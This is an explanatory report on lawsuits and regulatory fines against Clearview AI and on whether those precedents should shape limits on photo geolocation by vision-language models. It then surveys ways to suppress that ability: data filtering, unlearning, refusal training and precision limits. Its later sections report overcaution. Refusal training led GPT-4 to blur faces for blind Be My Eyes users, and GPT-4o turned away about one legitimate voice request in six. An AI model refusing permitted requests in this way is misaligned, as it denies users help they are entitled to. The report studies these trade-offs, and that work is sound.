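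Clearview didn't have the money for an ordinary cash settlement. The mediator, a retired federal judge, attested that it could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. The first talks collapsed in 2022. In the next round, the two sides agreed to tie the claimants' payment to the company's future value or revenue. If Clearview went public, merged or was sold, the claimants would receive the value of a 23% stake. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake, or demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement was approved, provided he did so by 30 September 2027. At the $225 million valuation, the 23% stake was worth $51.75 million. The settlement placed no new limits on Clearview's business.

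Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the fund, each resident of the other three named states five, and everyone else one. If the entire US population of about 340 million qualified and filed claims, there would be roughly 727 million shares, each worth about 7 cents before legal fees. Someone in Illinois would receive 71 cents and someone in Ohio 7 cents. Far fewer people would have claimed, so their payments would have been larger, but the fund was tiny compared with the $1,000 minimum in BIPA.

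Many people objected to where the money would come from. Public Citizen, a consumer group that represented two members of the nationwide class, argued that the deal effectively made people endorse the activity they had sued over, because they would gain only if Clearview prospered. Attorneys general from 23 states also opposed it, according to Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*. None of the eight original class representatives agreed to the settlement, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman of the Northern District of Illinois nevertheless approved it in March 2025, "after over five years of litigation" (*In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*).

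The Seventh Circuit overturned the approval on 13 July 2026, on narrower grounds than the objectors had hoped. Every representative who supported the deal lived in one of the four favoured states, so nobody had bargained only for the people who got a single share. Each extra share for Illinois left less for everyone else. The judges thought the ratios might well be fair, because BIPA claims are stronger, but said they could not tell without separate representatives and lawyers for the nationwide group. They also called the wholesale replacement of the original plaintiffs a potential "red flag".

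The court rejected the objectors' two main complaints about the settlement. It saw no inherent problem with giving people a stake in the company they had sued as payment. The realistic alternative was bankruptcy, which might have left them with nothing. The court also found that a settlement could be fair without stopping Clearview's conduct. Only the Illinois group had claims under BIPA, so the law could not support a nationwide ban, and the ACLU's order already covered private sales. The nationwide group claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that Clearview had profited unfairly at its expense, but the court found no case in which anyone had won an injunction over biometric data on that basis. It said the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate.

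The parties can now negotiate again, and the new deal could look much like the old one with better representation. The case shows the limits of fixed damages. They are a threat to a company with money, such as Facebook, but they are mostly uncollectable from a poorly funded startup, so the lawyers end up negotiating for a share of its growth.

A separate lawsuit in California could go further. Activists sued Clearview there in 2021 under the state's constitution and its consumer protection and privacy laws. A jury trial will begin on 1 March 2027, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*.

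### Europe's unpaid fines

European law restricts Clearview from the point of collection. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to collect personal data, even from a public web page, and a stronger justification for biometric data. People can ask what a company holds on them and have it erased. The regulation also covers companies outside the EU if their processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people inside it.

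Four national regulators fined Clearview on these grounds. Italy's was the first, fining the company €20 million in February 2022, according to *Facial recognition* (2022) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB brings together the EU's national regulators and republishes their announcements. Its *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* (2022) reports that Greece's regulator imposed the same fine that July.

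France fined Clearview another €20 million that October and ordered it to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete the data it already had. According to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023), Clearview had two months to show that it had complied but sent nothing, and the French regulator added a penalty of €5.2 million in April 2023.

The Dutch regulator's fine, decided in May 2024, was the largest at €30.5 million. The EDPB's summary lists violations including processing biometric data illegally, failing to inform people and leaving two access requests unanswered. The regulator also issued four orders, backed by further penalties, to end ongoing violations. Clearview's chief legal officer denied that the GDPR applied to the company and called the decision "unlawful" and "unenforceable", according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview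 AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*.

He may have been right about enforcement. The fines and the French penalty total €95.7 million, and noyb says that Clearview has ignored them. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025), citing noyb, reports that the company had not paid. Clearview has no office in the EU, so regulators there probably have little to seize, and American courts traditionally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. A company with European customers, staff or bank accounts could not have ignored the same decisions so easily.

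In October 2025 noyb tried another approach and filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some violations of data protection law are crimes. A criminal case can name managers personally, so they might face arrest if they travelled to Europe, even if authorities could not collect money from the company. The threat of arrest matters only if prosecutors take up the complaint and the managers want to visit Europe.

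### The British case

Britain is the only European country where Clearview has fought the regulator in court, and the litigation has lasted longer than the investigation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and its Australian counterpart began a joint investigation of the company in July 2020. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to delete data on British residents. By 2023 Clearview no longer served British organisations, but its customers elsewhere could still search for British faces (Clifford Chance, *Clearview AI appeals the ICO's monetary penalty notice*, 2023).

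Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which overturned the fine and the order in October 2023. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people in Britain. But it held that the GDPR and its British version did not cover this work, because by then all of Clearview's customers were foreign governments and their contractors, working on crime or national security.

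In November 2023, the ICO applied for permission to challenge this, but the First-tier Tribunal refused. The ICO renewed its application to the Upper Tribunal, which agreed in January 2025 to hear the case, according to updates to the ICO's *Information Commissioner seeks permission to appeal Clearview AI Inc ruling* (2023).

In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed the decision. It held that the GDPR's exclusion for certain activities that EU member states have kept under their own control does not cover a private company merely because its customers are foreign police forces. It also read "behavioural monitoring" broadly. Automatically collecting, sorting and storing data can count if someone may later use the results to profile a person, even if no human is watching. The tribunal also held that the law covers a company that does no monitoring itself if its processing is related to its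 customers' monitoring.

The UK Upper Tribunal decided only that the ICO had the power to act against Clearview AI, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection law*. It sent the questions of whether Clearview had broken the law and whether the fine was the right size back to the lower tribunal. The title of Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* therefore overstates the outcome. In the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), John Edwards, the commissioner at the time, welcomed the decision as confirmation that his office could protect British residents from companies based anywhere.

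Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The best public account of the arguments is *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), although it relies on a document from Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator. According to that account, Clearview denies that it monitors anyone's behaviour or that its processing is related to monitoring by its customers, and argues that the law doesn't cover work for foreign states in any case. Privacy International answered that only a state can claim a state's immunity. It added that if the judges find that Clearview itself monitors people, the appeal must fail, because the company claims no exemption for its own activities.

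Clearview also argued that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Scraped pictures aren't labeled with the person's country of residence, so a company ordered to remove all British residents might have to delete far more photos than theirs. That difficulty is real, but Clearview created it by collecting everyone's pictures without asking. The company has agreed to filter out at least some pictures from Illinois.

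No ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026. If Clearview loses, the First-tier Tribunal will still have to decide whether the company broke the law, and the ICO would then have the same trouble collecting its fine as the French and Dutch regulators.

### Canada

Canadian regulators reached a decision faster. In February 2021 the federal privacy commissioner and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta found that Clearview had broken Canadian law by collecting faces without consent. They rejected the argument that anyone may use pictures on social media because they are public. They recommended that Clearview delete all Canadians' data, which Lewis Silkin's *Clearview AI not in the clear* (2022) mistakenly describes as an order. Clearview had stopped serving Canadian customers in 2020 but declined to follow the other recommendations. The three provincial commissioners issued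 binding orders in December 2021.

Clearview challenged those orders in court and lost twice on the main points. The Supreme Court of British Columbia upheld that province's order in December 2024. Clearview had argued, among other things, that it could not tell which pictures showed residents of the province, and the commissioner had pointed to the steps it had offered to take in Illinois. In May 2025 an Alberta judge upheld that province's order too, but found that Alberta's privacy law restricted the use of public web pages so severely that it violated the constitutional right to free expression, and struck out part of its wording. Ordinary search engines also copy public pages without asking, so a consent rule that stops Clearview can easily apply to them too. Clearview was still appealing in Canada in October 2025.

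### Bans on scraping and on the trained model

Most of these cases apply general privacy laws to face search, but the EU has since adopted a rule aimed directly at it. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. "Untargeted" here means that the system collects whatever faces it finds, rather than only those of particular people. It doesn't refer to whether the developer intended to build a capability. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

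The ban removes the need to argue about consent or legal bases, since no purpose justifies this kind of collection. But it covers only databases built by scraping, so it doesn't apply to a police force that assembles one from its own arrest photos. The European Commission's guidelines also allow developers to gather faces from the web to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people, because such a model doesn't identify anyone. The ban may not apply to Clearview's current business either. The AI Act mainly covers systems that companies sell or use in the EU, or whose results people use there, and Clearview scrapes from outside the EU for customers who are also outside it.

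In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required a company to delete face recognition models as well as user data. The FTC said that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, used faces from those photos to develop its recognition software, and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under a settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum had to delete those people's photos, the face templates of users who had not given express consent, and any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

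The last item matters most because a model keeps what it has learned after a company erases its training photos. An order that covered only the data would have left Everalbum with most of the benefit. In practice the loss was limited, since deleting a model hurts a company far less once it has trained a replacement. Everalbum had already closed the app and renamed itself Paravision, and it said that its latest face recognition model used none of the app's photos. It continued to sell face recognition.

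### What changed, and what stayed lawful

The most successful measures restricted who could buy a search. Clearview gave up its private customers within four months of the New York Times article, and two years after that it was permanently barred from selling to them. The deletion demands in Europe and Canada were much broader but achieved much less, because Clearview could stay in business without private customers but not without its collection. The database grew from about three billion templates at the time of the ACLU's suit to more than 60 billion photos five years later.

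A court's power over the company also mattered more than the size of the penalty. Clearview, a New York company, could ignore a French regulator, but ignoring an Illinois judge would have put it in contempt of court in its own country. According to the Seventh Circuit, Clearview has also extended its opt-out programme to other states, or stopped doing business in them, when new privacy laws required it. Residents of California and Virginia can opt out, but New Yorkers cannot. New York's senate passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026.

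An opt-out is weaker protection than consent. To use it, people have to know that Clearview exists and send the company another picture of their face, and most people in the database will never do so.

Almost none of this stopped police from using face search. BIPA exempts contractors of state and local government, and the consent order lets Clearview keep serving public agencies outside Illinois. The company's customers today are federal and state agencies and their contractors. They include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency, according to *clearview*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts by Cushing and Masnick. Groups representing undocumented immigrants had helped bring the case, but the ban on private sales still let ICE, the customer those immigrants feared most, use Clearview.

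One argument for letting police keep the tool is that, as Judge Coleman noted, it had helped solve crimes and clear people who were wrongly accused. She was also concerned about excessive surveillance and racial inequity. In 2022, police in Georgia jailed Randal Reid for almost a week over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, reportedly after a Clearview search wrongly matched his face to security camera footage. The Seventh Circuit said that legislators should weigh such benefits and harms.

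Regulators elsewhere have sometimes acted against the police directly. Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police in February 2021 because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. In June 2021, Canada's federal privacy commissioner found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had broken the law by using it. Such decisions are easier to enforce than a fine on a foreign startup, because a police force can't move abroad or claim it is unable to pay.

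In Illinois, the ban on police access to Clearview's database is due to expire in May 2027. Clearview will then be free to offer the database to the Chicago police unless state legislators act or a new settlement extends the ban.

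## Does the face search precedent apply to photo geolocation?

The history of face search suggests an argument for limiting photo geolocation:

1. Face search turns a public photo into private knowledge about the person in it.
2. Photo geolocation does the same.
3. Society restricted face search.
4. Society should treat two abilities alike if they do the same thing to people.
5. So society should restrict photo geolocation.

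Face search fits this description. It turns a picture of a stranger into a name, and the name leads to an employer, a home town and old photos. Most of those facts were already online, but nobody could find them from the face alone.

The restrictions on face search were narrower than the argument implies. In the United States, Clearview lost its private customers but kept most of its police customers, so copying that outcome would mean keeping geolocation from the public and giving it to the police. BIPA, the law most responsible for these restrictions, applied to Clearview because the company computed face templates without consent. It would have applied even if no customer had ever run a search, so it did not target private knowledge as such. The analogy therefore depends on whether the reasons for restricting face search also hold for geolocation.

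### A name and a place

Face search and photo geolocation help different people. A man who photographs a stranger on a train needs her name before he can do much else, so face search helps him most. Geolocation is more useful to her former husband, who already knows her name and wants to find out where she lives now.

A location seldom identifies anyone by itself. Suppose a photo narrows someone's home down to a square kilometre with 5,000 residents. If the user also knows that the person is a 34-year-old woman, about 30 candidates remain, assuming that ages are spread evenly over 80 years. If the photo also shows a hospital lanyard on the door handle, that might narrow the candidates to one.

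Geolocation reveals private information from some public photos, but not from most. It adds nothing to a selfie in front of the Eiffel Tower, but it could expose the location of someone in hiding who posts the view from a balcony. Face search depends less on the picture, because it works with almost any clear photo of a face.

A person's location, unlike their face, can also change. Illinois legislators gave permanence as a reason for BIPA, since a person can replace a stolen card number but not a face. The location of a holiday photo is usually out of date within a week or two, but a home address stays accurate until the person moves, and a stalker may arrive before then. A leaked face template can do harm over a lifetime, but that doesn't make a leaked current address any safer. The two abilities also work well together, because face search can collect years of a person's photos for a model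 to locate.

### A database and a trained model

Clearview keeps a record for each face it finds, which it can delete or block from results. A vision-language model has no such record for someone's flat. It can locate the flat from general knowledge of roofs, plants and road markings, without a template of the resident's face. The main complaint against Clearview, that it took data from each person without asking, therefore applies much less to photo geolocation.

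The lack of a record also makes it harder to protect people individually. Clearview can honour an opt-out by matching the photo a person sends against its face templates. To offer the same opt-out for geolocation, a lab would have to build a face recognition system and check every new upload for that person. Even then, the opt-out would fail for a photo that shows only the view from the person's window.

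Another difference is that Clearview sells a product with one purpose. When it closed its private accounts, those customers lost only face search. A chatbot's knowledge of places also serves travellers, students and people sorting family albums. As Grainge and colleagues point out, the use of these models is hard to regulate because they are widely available and have many purposes. That is a good reason to draw limits narrowly, but it hardly excuses a lab from setting any once it has measured the ability and knows its product has it, even if it never meant to build it.

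### Biometric law and European privacy law

BIPA doesn't cover a location inferred from a photo's background. The Illinois act defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. It also covers information based on such an identifier if a company uses that information to identify someone. A mountain ridge behind a person is neither, and a model can locate it without scanning the person's face.

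European law covers much more. The GDPR and its British version define personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and list location data as something that can identify them. The definition includes opinions and inferences, even wrong ones. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. "Anna's flat is in Leeds" is therefore personal data about Anna, even if a model guessed it from the brickwork, though a statement that an empty street is in Leeds usually isn't personal data.

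Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide* (2026), from a project funded by the UK AI Security Institute, warns that these models can turn an ordinary photo into "sensitive personal information". In Europe, the GDPR gives special protection to sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions. A location counts as sensitive only when it reveals something of this kind, as when a model places a photo at a cancer clinic or a mosque. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2022 that data can qualify even if it reveals such a fact only indirectly.

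The charity also warns of gaps in accountability, and the GDPR's text partly supports this. The regulation exempts people who process data for purely personal reasons. The EU court reads that exemption narrowly, so a stalker might not qualify, but a regulator is unlikely to pursue an individual user. The exemption doesn't cover a company that provides the means of processing. A lab that runs a consumer chatbot decides how to process and store the photos people upload, which probably makes it a "controller", the party legally responsible for the processing. When a business uses the model through the developer interface, the business is usually the controller and the lab acts on its instructions. If someone runs an open-weight model at home, the developer never handles the photo, so only the user could be responsible, and the user may be exempt.

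A controller needs a legal basis for the inference. The most likely one is a "legitimate interest", which the company must weigh against the interests of the person in the photo. A woman trying to find out where her late grandmother's holiday pictures were taken would easily pass this test, but a man hunting for his former wife would fail it. Both might upload a picture of a house and ask where it is, so the lab may be unable to weigh the interests as the law requires. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on such a case. If one ruled against a lab, it would have a better chance of collecting a fine than regulators had with Clearview, because the largest American labs have offices and paying customers in Europe.

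The EU's AI Act has no specific rule on photo geolocation, and its ban on scraping faces doesn't extend to pictures of streets. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models do have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include serious effects on fundamental rights such as privacy. But their voluntary code of practice names only four risks that they must all examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each lab has to decide for itself whether to add locating people to the risks it examines.

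Tools for the police may face stricter rules. The EU AI Act lists profiling people during criminal investigations as a high-risk use, and EU law defines profiling to include analysing a person's location or movements. A product sold to detectives for tracing suspects through their photos could well count as high-risk. An ordinary chatbot would not, because the classification depends on the developer's intended use. A police force that adapted a chatbot to trace suspects could take on the developer's duties.

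### American laws on precise geolocation

Several American states give extra protection to "precise geolocation", but their definitions mostly suit data from phones and apps.

| Law | Wording | Does it cover a location inferred from a photo? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Data "derived from a device", within 1,850 feet | Doubtful |
| Connecticut | Information "derived from technology" that directly identifies a location within 1,750 feet | Arguable |
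| Maryland | Also includes data that a business infers from personal data | Probably, unless the photo was public |
| Federal bill of 2024 (not enacted) | Excludes information "derived solely from" a photograph | No |

California's definition also requires that someone use the data, or intend to use it, to locate a consumer, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Luo and colleagues relied on this law when they treated locations inferred from photos as sensitive. They may be wrong, because although a phone took the picture, the location comes from the bricks and street signs in it. If all data that had passed through a device counted, the words "derived from a device" would exclude almost nothing. California law could still protect an inferred location as ordinary personal information, but that protection is weaker.

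Connecticut's definition could more easily cover photo geolocation because it refers to technology, and a model is certainly technology. Charfoos, Reed and Berkowitz (2026), in *New State Privacy Rules Require Businesses to Assess High-Risk Activities*, describe the definition as covering GPS coordinates and other mechanisms that "directly identify" where someone is. But a company could argue that a guess based on architecture does not identify a location directly.

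The federal bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, would have settled the question in the companies' favour. Its text (govinfo) protects sensitive facts that a company derives from public information, but it doesn't count a location worked out from a photograph alone as precise geolocation. The drafters wrote this before chatbots were known to be good at locating photos. In April 2026, House Republicans introduced a different privacy bill. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026), in *SECURE Data Act*, call it the first major privacy bill in years. Two months later, Charfoos and colleagues still thought a federal law unlikely.

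Maryland has gone furthest. Since July 2026, its definition of sensitive data has included data that a business infers from personal data and uses to indicate a sensitive fact. Sourcepoint's *Maryland Becomes First State to Ban Targeted Food Pricing* (2026) explains that this includes inferred locations, whereas Colorado's rule on inferences covers matters such as health and religion but not location. A business in Maryland may process sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary for a product requested by the person the data describes, so a man's request to find his former wife would not qualify.

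A lab could get around this in at least two ways. The Maryland General Assembly's *Data Privacy Act* (2026) preserves a company's ability to provide a service "specifically requested by a consumer", and a lab could argue that the husband is a consumer too. The law also excludes publicly available information from personal data. If the wife's photo is on an open Instagram account, the lab could say that it inferred the location from public information, so the new clause doesn't apply. This argument would be weaker for a photo she shared only with friends. The exclusion doesn't apply to biometric data that a business collects without the person's knowledge, so a company couldn't use the public-photo argument to defend face search, but a lab could still use it to defend geolocation.

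Four states, including Maryland and Connecticut, also ban sales of precise geolocation data, according to Bloomberg Government's *California No Longer Standard-Setter on Privacy* (2026). These bans fit companies that sell location histories from phone apps, but a chatbot subscription is not obviously a sale of location data. The article also notes that no state has let consumers sue under a comprehensive privacy law. Individual lawsuits made BIPA so expensive for Facebook, whereas a person whom a chatbot helped to locate would depend on the state's attorney general to take up the case.

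### The photo was already public

A common-sense objection to any restriction is that the person chose to publish the photo. Anyone who posts a holiday picture accepts that strangers will look at it, and some of them can work out where it was taken. A model that works from the picture alone uses only what those strangers can see, and nobody proposes to stop skilled people, such as GeoGuessr champions, from looking at photos on Instagram.

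Clearview turned this objection into a constitutional defence in October 2020, when it asked the Illinois court to dismiss the ACLU's case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected its work with public photos. The plaintiffs replied that BIPA did not directly regulate speech, according to DAIL's *ACLU v. Clearview AI, Inc* (2021), an entry in a database of AI lawsuits. The outcome depended largely on how strictly the court would examine the law. Under "strict scrutiny", a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Under "intermediate scrutiny", it must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without restricting much more speech than necessary.

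The judge rejected Clearview's defence in August 2021. She accepted that computing templates had some protection as speech, because it was a step towards giving customers information. But she applied intermediate scrutiny and found that BIPA passed, because it protected privacy without favouring any message and still let Clearview use public photos as long as it didn't scan faces without consent. She also rejected the idea that people may do whatever they like with something because it is public. The case then settled, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

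That reasoning would give only limited support to a law against photo geolocation. BIPA regulates the making of a template, which happens before anyone tells a customer anything. A law that stopped a chatbot from telling users where a photo was taken would regulate the answer itself, and American courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech by its subject. Many states exempt public information from their privacy laws because of First Amendment concerns, according to *The American Privacy Rights Act's definition of covered data*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A law that punished stalking, whatever tools the stalker used, would be easier to defend under the First Amendment. A lab may still decline to geolocate photos, because the First Amendment restrains only governments.

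The most convincing reply to the objection is that public information can still take a lot of work to find and use. The US Supreme Court recognised this in 1989, when it held that people have a privacy interest in an FBI summary of their criminal record, even if each entry is available in some courthouse. In a 2012 case about police tracking of a car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the greatest protections of privacy had once been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following someone for a month took a team of officers, so the police rarely did it.

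Anthropic makes the same argument about intelligence work. It expects cheaper analysis to let individuals and small groups do work that was previously beyond them, and to let large organisations go through data they already hold but never had the staff to examine.

Suppose an analyst charges $50 an hour and takes three hours to locate a photo. Locating 10,000 photos from people who attended a demonstration would cost $1.5 million, so the police would choose a few suspects. If a model did the job for five cents a photo, it would cost $500, and the police would have little reason to leave anyone out. Many of the answers would be wrong, but the police could check the promising ones.

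The drop in cost also weakens the claim that people accepted the risk by posting photos. Someone who posted the view from her balcony in 2015 had no reason to expect that any stranger would soon be able to locate it for almost no money. The person in a photo is also often not the person who posted it.

Still, lower cost alone can't settle whether to restrict photo geolocation. Search engines also made it cheaper to find people, and few would want to undo that. When locating photos was expensive, the expense protected war criminals from investigators as well as women from violent husbands, and it never protected anyone whose stalker could afford a detective. Lower cost exposes more people, and whether that justifies a restriction depends on who they are and how badly they could be hurt.

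### A photograph from a hotel window

Suppose a woman joins a banned demonstration in a foreign city, returns to her hotel and photographs the police beating people in the square below. She posts the picture under a pseudonym, and no face in it is recognisable.

Face search would find nothing. A vision-language model might name the square from its tram stop and rooftops, and the camera angle would then point to the hotel. Suppose 40 of the hotel's 200 rooms face the square, and eight of those are at about the right height. The guest register would list only a handful of names for those eight rooms. The police can get the register and an ordinary stranger can't, yet a rule modelled on the Clearview settlement would protect her from strangers rather than the police. Maryland's law is a different model. Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) reports that the state's 2026 amendments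 restrict some sales of personal data to government units involved in civil immigration enforcement.

A journalist who wants to prove that the beating happened would upload the same photo and ask the same question. A model that named the square but not the window would give the journalist enough, but it would do little to protect the woman, because officers could go to the square and identify the window themselves.

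American privacy law would do little to protect her. BIPA doesn't apply to a photo without a face. California's law excludes public information and also truthful, lawfully obtained information on matters of public concern, which surely include a protest. Maryland's new clause on inferences probably wouldn't help her even if she lived there, because she posted the photo publicly.

The GDPR fits her case better, if it applies. The EU court held in 2016 that data can be personal even when someone else holds the details needed to identify the person, provided there is a realistic legal way to get them. The window's location would probably qualify because the hotel register could link it to her, and it also reveals her political opinions. But the GDPR doesn't govern criminal investigations by European police, who have separate data protection rules, and the police of an authoritarian state outside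 Europe would ignore both. A European regulator could realistically hold only the lab to account, and the lab would see only a photo of a square and a question about where it is.

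## Suppressing a capability: methods, costs and limits

A lab that can't tell a stalker's question from a journalist's could suppress the capability for everyone. It can try to keep the knowledge out of the model, remove it later, train the model not to use it, or add safeguards to the finished product. OpenAI had some success stopping a model from naming faces. Photo geolocation is harder to suppress because a model can infer a place from thousands of ordinary facts about signs, plants and buildings, which it also uses for other tasks.

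### Filtering the training data

The earliest a lab can act is before training, when it can use a keyword list or a small classifier to find and remove data that teaches the unwanted subject. If the filter works, the model never learns the subject and so can't reveal it.

The best evidence comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed texts relevant to biological weapons. The models did badly on questions about that subject and about as well as models trained on unfiltered data on everything else. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on such text, but the suppression lasted through as many as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). However, the models could still use dangerous information that someone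 pasted into the prompt.

Few people need to know how to handle a dangerous virus, so a lab can remove documents on the subject from the training data without losing much. Geographic information is spread much more widely through that data. A model trained without the captions from which CLIP learned about places would be worse at describing a holiday photo or naming a tree. It might still read a street name off a wall and recognise the language as Portuguese. If it could search the web, it could look up much of what the filter had removed.

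A partial filter seems more practical. A lab could strip coordinates and street addresses from captions, which might reduce the model's precision while leaving it able to recognise cities. Nobody appears to have tested this on a large model. A lab could also avoid training the model on geolocation tasks. If Daniel Kang is right that OpenAI trained o3 on tasks resembling GeoGuessr, most users would have lost nothing had OpenAI dropped them. But the skill would have remained, because OpenAI's later models could still locate many photos in Goedecke's test, though less precisely than o3.

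Filtering training data suits face recognition better than geolocation. A lab could remove the names from captions of private people's photos, and the model would lose little else. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, GPT-4 could recognise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whose picture is all over the internet, but not someone with only a few photos online.

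### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning tries to take knowledge out of a finished model. The developer collects examples of what the model should lose (the forget set) and of what it should keep (the retain set). A simple version then adjusts the model's parameters to minimise

L(retain) − λ · L(forget)

where L is the model's average error on a set and λ controls how hard the training pushes it to forget. Because of the minus sign, the model improves its score by getting worse at the forget set.

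Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, is far cheaper than training a new one, but the knowledge often survives in a form that further training can bring back. When Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) retrained "unlearned" models on some of the facts they had supposedly lost, the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the others. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by existing unlearning methods. The weakness matters less for a chatbot that runs on the lab's own servers, since its users can't retrain it.

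For geolocation, the developer would struggle even to compile the forget and retain sets. A photo of a Galician road lined with eucalyptus belongs in the forget set when someone asks where it was taken and in the retain set when someone asks what the trees are. The model uses the same knowledge of eucalyptus to answer both questions, so training that damages one answer would probably damage the other.

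### How OpenAI stopped GPT-4 from naming faces

Refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves its knowledge in place. Developers show the model examples of unwanted requests paired with refusals, then reward it for refusing similar requests.

The main precedent is GPT-4 with vision, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, gave to testers from March 2023 and released that September. OpenAI tested whether the model would identify people in photos of celebrities, members of Congress and employees, who stood in for private individuals. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that after OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests, it did so more than 98% of the time, and its accuracy at naming people fell to 0%.

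That score of zero is what one would expect from a model that refuses to choose an answer, and it doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to recognize the faces. OpenAI's accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 20%.

Restricting how GPT-4 described people hurt blind users first. Be My Eyes, which builds tools for people with impaired vision, had been testing an app that used GPT-4 to describe photos from a user's phone. By September 2023, the trial had grown from nearly 200 testers to 16,000, who were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day. Many wanted to know what the people around them looked like, but OpenAI's system had begun to blur faces or leave people out of its descriptions.

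Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) says that users wanted the basic description a sighted person gets by looking around, so that they could check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. It stresses that the organisation was not asking for the app to name anyone. It also warns users that the app might fail altogether on some photos of people while Be My Eyes and OpenAI looked for a solution. A week later, OpenAI said that it was designing a way for the app to describe faces without naming anyone, and that it hoped one day to let blind people identify others as sighted people do.

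A restriction aimed at one ability had removed a broader and more useful one. Something similar could happen with location. If a model learned to avoid saying where a photo was taken, it might also stop describing the street to a blind person who was lost.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse to name people but was more lenient about location. The company measured how well the model could locate photos and acknowledged that this ability could expose people who did not want to be found. But it noted that the model usually got no further than the city, which made it less likely that anyone could find a person's precise location with the model alone. That argument was reasonable in 2023, but it no longer holds for models that can sometimes find the right street.

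### Voices, and the rules since

In 2024, OpenAI similarly trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, the released model refused 98% of the requests it should have refused and answered 83% of those it should have answered, so it turned away about one legitimate request in six.

The legitimate requests included famous quotations. If someone recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address, GPT-4o may name Abraham Lincoln, because the words alone identify him. A lab could apply a similar rule to photos, letting a model read out a visible place name but not infer a location from rooftops. This rule would be easy to explain but would protect people poorly, because a legible street sign and house number reveal an address more reliably than rooftops do.

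Labs have kept rules against naming faces. Anthropic's 2025 developer documentation says customers cannot use Claude to name people in images and that the model refuses to do so. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid building face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. Anthropic's usage policy also forbids tracking someone's physical location without their consent, which would cover a stalker who uses Claude to locate photos. But that rule depends on the user's purpose, and a model can recognise a request to name a face much more easily than it can recognise a stalker.

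### Limiting how precise the answer is

A model can also give a vaguer answer instead of refusing. Mendes, Chen and colleagues made an early attempt at this in *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (2024). They collected 1,000 conversations in which people asked GPT-4 with vision where a photo was taken, and labelled how much the model had revealed at each turn. They then tested whether other models could moderate such conversations by flagging when an answer became too specific. When the limit was set at country or city, general-purpose models given only instructions did as well as models trained for the task. Finer limits, such as withholding a restaurant's name, seemed to require that training.

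When an administrator limits location answers to the city level, the limit applies to every photo. It needlessly prevents the model from identifying a famous casino, yet still lets a woman's former partner find out which city she has moved to.

Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, proposed that the limit should depend on what the photo shows. Annotators looked at 1,200 photos and decided whether a model should give the exact location, only the country or city, or nothing that specific. Their guidelines called for withholding the location of protests, illegal acts and children. The researchers then asked 14 models where each photo was taken. These are the results for five of them:

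| Model | Too specific | Too vague |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 6.9% |
| o3 | 38.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.5% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% |

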